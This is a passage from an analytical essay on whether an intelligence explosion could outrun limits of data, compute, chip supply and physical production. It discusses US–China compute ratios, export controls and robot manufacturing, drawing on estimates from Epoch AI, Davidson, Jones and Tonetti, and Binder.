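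Records of a real task exist only if someone has done the task and recorded it. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For other jobs, Reed compares today's training to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Such records can also be slow to collect. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how fast developers can test each version on the road.

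### How much past progress came from better data

Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency include improvements in data, because better data also saves training compute. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the measured gains. The models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI draws on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which lists few recent algorithmic improvements with a massive effect. The main ones, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, depend on good data.

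Training a model on a larger model's output shows how big the gains from data can be. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving. Epoch AI is not convinced that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress.

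The Dwarkesh Podcast, which Patel hosts, published an experiment that measured the effects of newer data and newer training recipes separately. Small models were trained on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks 12-fold. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Because the gains overlap, making both changes cut it about 15-fold, not the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

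The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data at the frontier. Small models probably benefit more from clean data than large ones do, and many improvements in training recipes were useful mainly because they made large training runs possible. Most of the text collections were also selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text.

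If that source ran out, forecasts based on past progress would be too high. In an extreme case, where data had supplied two-thirds of the growth in efficiency and then stopped contributing, a return to research, r, of 1.2 would fall to 0.4, far too low for a software explosion. Patel (2026) is more optimistic, and argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to produce synthetic text. They needed no expertise outside machine learning, so automated researchers could do the same work faster.

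Better data could also ease the compute bottleneck. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and raises the possibility that better training environments alone could drive an explosion in capabilities.

### Narrow and broad capability

An AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms narrow capability, and the ability to raise economic output broad capability. Only narrow capability feeds back into research. For research to accelerate, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency must speed up algorithmic progress by more than 1%. For broad capability to accelerate too, the condition is

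(strength of the research loop) + (superelasticity) > 1

The superelasticity is the percentage by which a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes how strongly broad capability responds to algorithms. If missing data weakens that response, the superelasticity is negative and the research loop has to be stronger to compensate.

Suppose broad capability is a CES function of algorithms and real-task data, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If algorithms become 100 times as good while the data stays the same, broad capability does not quite double. The superelasticity is then close to −1, so the research loop would need a strength of nearly 2 instead of 1.

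Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields stays slow. But they also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

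### Davidson's case that data will not stop an explosion

Davidson expects software progress to reduce the need for data as well as compute, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't need ever more data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. Once AI is superhuman at research, it could develop a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than people do.

Davidson does expect two slowdowns. Developers now improve their data by extracting what people already know. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. The first slowdown comes when AI is better than any person and must construct better examples itself. The second comes from new methods. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts and programs that use it, but there are no such examples for a technique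 that AI has just invented.

Davidson thinks these handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the handicaps, these steps take six months and six weeks respectively.

In the growth equation, a constant handicap lowers θ and leaves r unchanged, so Davidson is right if the handicap is constant. If good data instead gets harder to construct the further AI moves beyond human ability, β rises and r falls. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.75, the growth rate rises by only 9% with each doubling of efficiency, so an extra handicap that grows by 9% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. However, Davidson mentions that data may already be getting harder to improve as it approaches the human level, in which case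 past trends include the slowdown and progress could speed up after passing that level.

After the explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of jobs. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens, which would yield 300 years of experience per job in four months. Learning algorithms usually transfer well between fields, even though trained models do not. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and robot control. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

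### Replies to Davidson

Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* contains the best reply to Davidson's essay, though Reed wrote it four months earlier. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, but efficiency doesn't help if there are none. AI also can't simulate the missing data if it depends on how customers, voters or enemies will react, because nobody knows that until they react. Reed also doubts that AI researchers could recognize a good general learning algorithm without testing it on a varied set of real problems. Automatic tests can mislead even in coding, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that graders accept on one popular benchmark.

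Patel has a partial answer to this last point. Researchers could measure how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. These tests reward the ability to learn and require no data from the economy. They would help a developer find a better learning algorithm, but they wouldn't reveal how a particular hospital or factory works.

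The recording plan could supply some of that knowledge, but AI would probably have to learn much more efficiently than it does now. If a person needs ten years to become an expert, 300 years of recordings would give AI 30 times as much experience to learn from. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, people take in about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much. To narrow that gap to a factor of 30, models would have to learn at least 3,000 times as efficiently. This comparison is rough, because a model that already knows a lot may need less data for each new job. Larger models wouldn't be enough, since even infinitely many parameters would cut the data requirement only about tenfold under a standard scaling law.

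Past progress offers little guidance on whether better algorithms will close this gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that most algorithmic progress in language models has reduced the need for data. Epoch AI's researchers produced a finding of this kind, but Epoch AI calls it weak evidence because small changes to the calculation can reverse it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms for image recognition mostly saved compute rather than data.

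Recording more people also doesn't shorten the tasks. In four months, 1,000 cameras can capture many sales calls, but they can't capture a five-year product launch from start to finish. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Reed expects such frictions to delay a takeoff by several years. Davidson's plan is therefore more convincing for computer work with quick results than for jobs in which people learn only years later whether they were right.

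### What data does to the gap

Scarce data can hold the leader back more than the follower, because the leader has better algorithms but too little data to make full use of them. The table continues the CES illustration and assumes that the leader's algorithms are ten times as good as the follower's (100 times today's level against 10 times). In the middle column, better algorithms do not change the value of each example, while in the right-hand column they raise it in proportion to their own improvement, as a more sample-efficient learner would.

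| Leader's data compared with follower's | Lead in broad capability, data not stretched | Lead in broad capability, data stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.1 times | 10 times |
| Twice as much | 2.2 times | 13 times |
| Four times as much | 4.2 times | 16 times |

If both developers must wait for the same slow feedback, a tenfold lead in algorithms gives almost no advantage outside AI research, and the lead in broad capability roughly equals the lead in data. But if Davidson is right about sample efficiency, algorithms matter far more than data.

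Even a modest delay to the leader can help the follower. In Forethought's example, the leader needs five months to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, or seven and a half with the data handicaps. If the follower reaches human level six months after the leader, the leader will have had superintelligence for a month without the handicaps, but will still be six weeks away from it with them.

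The leader may also collect more data because a better model attracts more customers, whose use produces data that improves the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind, through economic output. In a simple version, the outcome depends on the percentage by which 1% more data raises capability, multiplied by the percentage by which 1% more capability raises use. The leader's relative advantage in data keeps growing if this product exceeds 1, and fades as both developers collect more data if it is below 1. For example, if 1% more data raises capability by 0.2%, a model that is 1% better must attract more than 5% more use for the advantage to grow.

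Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, and spending wouldn't show how much each additional user improves a model. More users also don't always give a developer more training data. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data, because those customers fear that a model trained on it would help their competitors. Davidson expects exclusive deals that give each customer an AI nobody else can use to solve this. Such deals would bring the developer revenue but would not let it combine what it learns from different companies.

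Other data spreads easily. McIntyre's company sells to several frontier developers, so a follower with enough money can buy from the same supplier. The Dwarkesh Podcast cites an estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, and attributes this to followers training on the output of public models. The short lag could also be explained by algorithms spreading quickly.

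Reed thinks owners of real-world data have much more power than they realize, and mentions Europe's stock of scientific and industrial data. If these owners sell to everyone, the follower gains too, but a sale only to the highest bidder would probably go to the richer developer. A leader could also avoid negotiating for data by running businesses itself. Reed suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic might do best to take over industries one at a time, which would give it records no rival could buy.

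## Chips and data centers: what sets the compute ratio

When scarce compute limits research effort, the leader's long-run advantage in algorithms is κ^r, where κ is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. For new chips, κ is how many times as much the leader spends, multiplied by how many times as much the follower pays for the same compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive, so they were buying roughly a sixth as much compute.

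Developers also have the chips they bought earlier, but these soon matter less. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide 70% of capacity.

Suppose a leader has four times the follower's compute, and their combined stock grows 3.3-fold in a year. The compute ratio κ falls from 4 to 1.4 if they split the new chips equally, but rises to 15.5 if the leader gets them all. If the stock grew only 30% a year, an equal split would lower κ only to 2.7. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so growth in the stock may already be slowing.

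### From chip design to power supply

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. TSMC prints the circuits by lithography, which projects patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. The finished servers need a building and electricity.

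| Stage | Current pace | What better AI might speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia's Rubin ships in 2026, its successor Feynman in 2028 | Layout, simulation, error checking | Making and testing sample chips |
| Lithography | China unlikely to have its own advanced machines before 2030 | Machine design and control | Building and aligning precision parts |
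| Fabrication | TSMC's next two processes due by 2028 and 2029; new factories take years | Finding the causes of defects | Building factories, installing equipment |
| Data center | 24 months in the US, 42 in Germany | Planning, permit applications | Construction, electrical equipment |
| Grid connection | About three years in Scotland, five or more elsewhere in Britain | Managing flexible demand | Official approval, new power lines |

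The savings in the third column are guesses based on which steps consist mainly of thinking, and nobody has measured them. AI could probably help soonest with yield, the share of chips that work, because a higher yield gives more chips from existing factories. Yield is a serious problem for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei shrank each piece of processor silicon in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect.

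The data center times come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which counts from project approval to running chips. Individual projects can be much faster. OpenAI had the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports a build time of 12 months for 100 megawatts in China.

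Developers already pay heavily for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. Much of the delay comes from waiting for permits and grid connections. AI can write the applications quickly, but officials still have to approve them.

### Who has the compute

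Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. In 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%. Google holds about a quarter of the world total. In November 2026, the Hoover Institution's *America and China* put American compute at roughly seven times China's.

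Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use. Google needs many of its chips for its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI lists Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center but Anthropic as its user. Contracts for future capacity also matter. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI has contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic.

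The most detailed recent comparison is between Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is one of China's largest AI data centers, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated Horinger's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably contains. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

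The compute gap won't close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the site's land was cleared in October 2023 and that work on the first AI building began in June 2025. It projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

But the compute ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2 can differ from the ratio between China and the United States, because each site holds a small part of its country's compute. Horinger has about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Together, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, or more than eight times Horinger's compute, and China also has Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough for about 20 sites the size of Colossus 2, and Huawei to ship 880,000.

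| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centers, US to China, end of 2026 | 2.3 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| AI compute, US to China, 2024 | 5 | AI Futures Project |
| AI compute, US to China, November 2026 | 7 | Hoover Institution |
| Colossus 2 to Horinger | 14 | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute of chips made in 2026, Nvidia to Huawei | 26 | Epoch AI |

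The choice greatly affects forecasts. At r = 0.8, increasing κ from 7 to 14 raises the long-run capability ratio from 4.7 to 8.3.

### Pooling a country's chips

If the leader and follower are single projects, κ also depends on how each country divides its chips among projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. Google had about 15% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%, so κ between those two companies was about 15. If each country had put all its chips into one project, κ would have been 5.

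In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's compute, in a single national effort. American compute stays divided among companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20% of the world total. κ between that company and the Chinese effort is then only 1.5 to 2, although the United States has five times as many chips as China. Pooling has a smaller effect with the newer figures. If the United States has 75% of the world's compute and seven times as much as China, China has about 11%. Two-thirds of that is 7%, which would give a κ of 3.5 when compared with Google's quarter of the world's compute.

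A government could pool chips much faster than it could build factories, though it would have to take them from companies that use them for other things. Chips scattered across many sites are also better suited to separate experiments than to one very large training run. China can gain from pooling only once, and if the United States responded by pooling the same share of its own chips, κ would return to the ratio between the two countries' compute.

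### Export controls

American controls on chip sales to China began in 2022, but their strictness has varied. In January 2026, the US government moved from a presumption of refusing export licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 to judging applications case by case, under conditions that Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. One licensing decision could therefore change κ more than several years of factory construction.

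Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. The United States restricted this too on November 19, 2026. Advanced chips now require a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop remote computing from undermining the limits on physical shipments.

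Nvidia had already imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners (Downing 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Within a week of the rule taking effect, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips were falling and Asian data centers were looking for American customers (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

If American developers rent the compute that Chinese developers have lost, κ rises mostly because of the Chinese loss. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and two units move from China to the United States. The ratio rises from 7 to 9, but it would have reached 8.75 if nobody had rented the idle chips.

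Smuggling, by contrast, lowers κ. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is almost nine times the power of the computing equipment now running at Horinger, so anyone who infers China's compute from Huawei's production alone will overestimate κ.

### China's own chips

Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips have on average about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's. Memory is the main constraint. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about a third of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will run out by the end of the year.

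Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but this may not raise Huawei's share of world output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese memory alone. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Huawei about 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise this to about 11%.

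The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If AI doesn't automate its own research until then, κ could be much lower than it is today. China also has plenty of energy, and TIME notes that this could become critical once China has more chips. A conflict that stopped chip production in Taiwan would lower κ sooner, because it would cut off most of the leader's new chips.

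### Two slower loops

More compute raises the limit on how fast a developer can do research, and Forethought distinguishes two feedback loops that would supply it. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI helps build more factories, equipment and power plants, either by directing the work or by earning the money to pay for it.

Both loops are slower than a software loop, because a better design doesn't improve the chips a developer already has. For example, if total computing power would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, doubling the power of every new chip makes the total at the end of that year only 1.7 times what it would have been.

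The developer also has to wait before production starts. Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to design, six to manufacture and four to install. An AI that designed it in one month would shorten the cycle from 22 months to 11, and even instant design would leave ten months. Factories and power plants also delay the chip-production loop, although it can continue after chip designs approach their physical limits.

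These loops also affect the gap differently. If AI helps TSMC raise its yield or Nvidia design a better chip, every customer can buy the result, and κ may not change. A leader keeps the advantage only if it designs its own chips, as Google does, and keeps the designs secret. Rivals in the same country could therefore stay close while a country under export controls falls further behind. Epoch AI expects a similar pattern even without a strong AI loop. Nvidia's chips now have about twice as many transistors per square millimeter as Huawei's, and stacked circuits should raise that ratio to nearly four in 2028.

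### When a leader can outbid its rivals

Shared suppliers keep the compute ratio κ stable if they charge every developer the same price and developers' budgets grow at the same rate. Suppliers also have a reason to keep several large customers, because a single buyer could dictate terms. Long contracts delay any change in the ratio, since a leader with new money can't buy chips or power that a rival has already reserved.

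κ can rise quickly when a leader's revenue grows faster than its rivals' and supply can't expand to match. Suppose two developers have 50 units of compute each. If the leader buys 20 more and suppliers can make them, κ is 1.4. If supply is fixed and the 20 units come from the follower, κ is 2.3.

The supply of chips and memory is already tight. Second Thoughts describes a sharp rise in rental prices for four-year-old H100s in the spring of 2026, and cites a forecast that AI will use 69% of the world's memory production in 2027. As it becomes harder to shift factories from other products to AI, more of the compute the leader gains will be compute that a rival would otherwise have had.

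A leader with better models can outbid others for chips if those models earn more per chip. If an hour on the same chip brings the leader twice as much revenue as it brings a follower, the leader can pay up to twice as much rent. But a rival can also bid with money from other businesses, and Google has more of that than any AI startup. The leader may also get compute without outbidding anyone, if a rival has more than it can use. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in record time, but its models attracted too little demand to use it, so it let Anthropic use the capacity. That raised Anthropic's compute relative to SpaceXAI's without either company buying a new chip.

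## Physical testing and production

Better AI can help a leader design a medicine, a weapon or a robot before its rivals do, but the design is useless until someone builds it. Engineers must make prototypes and find out how they fail, doctors must give drugs to patients and wait for the results, and manufacturers must equip factories. As with chip factories, faster thinking shortens only part of this work.

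### How long trials and factories take

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a well-documented case. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its projects reach a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. The company also reports that rentosertib took 30 months to go from the start of the project to the first tests in people. Its chief executive told reporters that after the design stage, development moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

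*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the rest of the schedule. Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019 and launched the final trial in July 2026. It expects to finish enrolling the 320 patients in November 2028, treat each of them for 52 weeks, and have results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030. The whole process would take nearly 11 years, and more than nine even if designing the drug had taken no time. More hospitals could speed up enrollment but could not shorten the 52-week treatment.

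Urgency can greatly shorten trials. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine entered human trials on March 16, 2020, 65 days after researchers published the virus's genome, according to *Emerging Therapeutic Modalities against COVID-19*. The review *SARS-CoV-2* reports that the vaccine's phase III trial began 19 weeks later, on July 27. Part of the delay in ordinary drug development therefore comes from money, recruitment and caution, and a government in a race could reduce that delay.

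For robots, the main delay is in production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses Tesla's Shanghai car plant as a guide, because assembling cars resembles assembling humanoid robots. Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production there in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, but two years or more in most Western countries. Starting a whole industry takes longer. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, despite massive government funding.

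So far, simulation and prediction have mostly shortened the early steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that experiments would have taken 80 years to match one year's output of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It also mentions simulations of new materials, robots' movements and how the body processes a drug. These tools help researchers choose what to build, but they don't replace the final test, which is partly meant to reveal effects that nobody knew to simulate.

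### The technology-growth equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To allow for physical research inputs, they use this version of the growth equation:

dA/dt = α · A^(1−β) · (C^0.7 · P^0.3)^λ

Here A is the technology level of the whole economy, not the efficiency of AI algorithms. C is cognitive labor, P is the physical labor and equipment used in research, and α is a constant. The weight of 0.7 on cognition comes from labor's share of American research spending. This is a rough guide, because some of that labor is physical and AI could do some of what the other 30% now pays for. With λ set at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the returns to research, r, are only 0.31, far below most estimates for AI software.

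Suppose research effort depends on cognitive labor (C) and physical inputs (P), both measured relative to today's levels, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula C^0.7 × P^0.3 assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 1. If cognitive labor rises 1,000-fold and physical inputs stay fixed, research effort rises 1,000^0.7-fold, or about 126-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort is instead 1/(0.3/P + 0.7/C). With physical inputs fixed, this can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times today's level, however much cognitive labor grows.

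The table extends this comparison to the pace of progress. The last column assumes that cognitive labor stays at 1,000 times today's level for ten years. One year of progress means 1.25% productivity growth, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for the normal trend.

| σ | Effort from 1,000 times the cognitive labor | Limit with unlimited cognitive labor | Initial speed of progress | Normal years of progress in a decade |
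|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 18 |
| 0.7 | 13 times | 17 times | 6.7 times | 37 |
| 1 | 126 times | None | 38 times | 84 |

With fixed physical inputs, even unlimited cognitive labor produces a century of progress in a decade only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labor and physical inputs, is at least about 0.82. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast therefore depends heavily on this elasticity, which they assume rather than estimate.

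They expect physical limits to be less severe than this for several reasons. Physical inputs would grow, because laboratories could employ many more people to run experiments under AI direction and later use robots. Abundant thinking would also allow better-designed experiments, as in AI research. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

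The argument about averages is less useful to a leader that wants one particular product. A new aircraft needs an engine, suitable materials and flight tests, and a breakthrough in mathematics can't replace any of them. Experiments that researchers have to do one after another are also a serious problem for the forecast. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse model progress as rising only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

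### Weak links in the economy

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones made a similar argument about the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which models AI as capital that replaces labor in a growing range of tasks. If the tasks are complements, the tasks still left to people hold back output, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. Economists call such tasks weak links.

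Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much this matters. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Their main value for σ is 0.3. The table gives the resulting multiples of today's output.

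| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in every cognitive job would thus raise output by only 19% (the paper gives 18%). The history of computing offers some support for such a small gain. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a comparable device in the early 1970s, yet falling prices have kept computing's share of the economy small.

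Jones and Tonetti also simulate economic growth, with automation producing new ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

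These simulations rest on shaky historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call heroic. With their main figures, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation actually happened half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. These figures affect the dates in the forecasts but not the logic of weak links.

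### Robots that build robots

The most common reply is that robots will eventually do the remaining human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. It forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and that the economy will grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything, so the disagreement is mostly about when that will happen.

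*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together while supplying one another. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

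This calculation keeps production methods fixed, so extra software can't make up for a shortage of steel. Output still grows exponentially because the automated economy can make more of every input, including its workers. Complementarity limits growth only when something essential, such as the number of people, is hard to expand.

Binder also thinks a few tasks that still need people would matter less than one might expect, because workers who lose other jobs could do them. If people are still needed for one task in 20, and tasks must be done in fixed proportions (a σ of zero), output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. By Jones and Tonetti's formulas, a σ of 0.3 would allow growth of about 72-fold from an economy in which people did everything. The 3.6-fold gain in the table assumes that nobody changes jobs. In practice, workers would need time to retrain, for example from accountant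 to electrician.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which includes teaching and nursing, while Binder forecasts the output of physical goods. Drone production matters more than GDP in an arms race, and it could double every year in a country whose GDP grows modestly because its schools and hospitals still need people.

Even if overall production can eventually double quickly, Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

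Denain and Rivière's estimates for robots also point to a slow start. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Existing production of precision gears for robot joints would be enough for at most about 500,000 robots a year, even if none of the gears went to other uses. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, which is still small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots building other robots. Superhuman AI might therefore expand production faster, but it would first have to get the extra gear factories built.

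### What physical delay does to a race

Suppose a leader designs a useful robot six months before its follower, and each starts building a factory as soon as its own design is finished. If both factories take two years, the leader's robots still come out six months earlier, but by then the follower has had two years to learn what it can about the leader's design and improve its own.

A follower can start producing robots before the leader if it builds factories faster. With Denain and Rivière's figures, an American leader that takes 24 months to build a new factory would finish nine months after a Chinese follower that starts six months later but takes only nine months. The leader could avoid this by converting an existing car plant, which takes six to ten months in the United States. If the conversion took eight months, it would start producing robots seven months before the follower.

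Existing industry also matters once production starts to grow by itself. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But this assumes that both sides start from the same base. If the follower's industrial base is three times as large as the leader's, the leader ends up only a third ahead, and with a one-year head start it would be behind. (Whether a country could use such growth to outgrow the rest of the world is a separate question.)

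The country with the best AI may therefore not be the one that gains the most from it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to human-level AI but win the race to industrial dominance. China already has some of the necessary industry. Unitree, a Chinese company, has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots, and the country's robot makers often have suppliers and customers nearby, which lets them improve parts quickly. Binder expects production to move to places where regulation allows it, which could add to China's advantage.

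For this to happen, the follower's AI has to be good enough to run its factories and robots, but it doesn't have to be the best. A slightly clumsier robot that has already been built is more useful than a better one that can't be built until a factory is ready. A large lead in AI could still matter after production, since a developer can improve existing robots by updating their software.

Software attacks can avoid the delays of physical testing and production. Jones notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack a financial system or a virology laboratory without building anything physical first. A leading developer could therefore threaten a rival's factories well before it could match their output.

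## How far behind followers are, and what narrows the gap

A country with strong industry can gain from AI only if its models are good enough to run its factories, so it matters how far behind followers are. Published estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones range from about one to 14 months, depending on the date and the test.

### Measured lags since 2023

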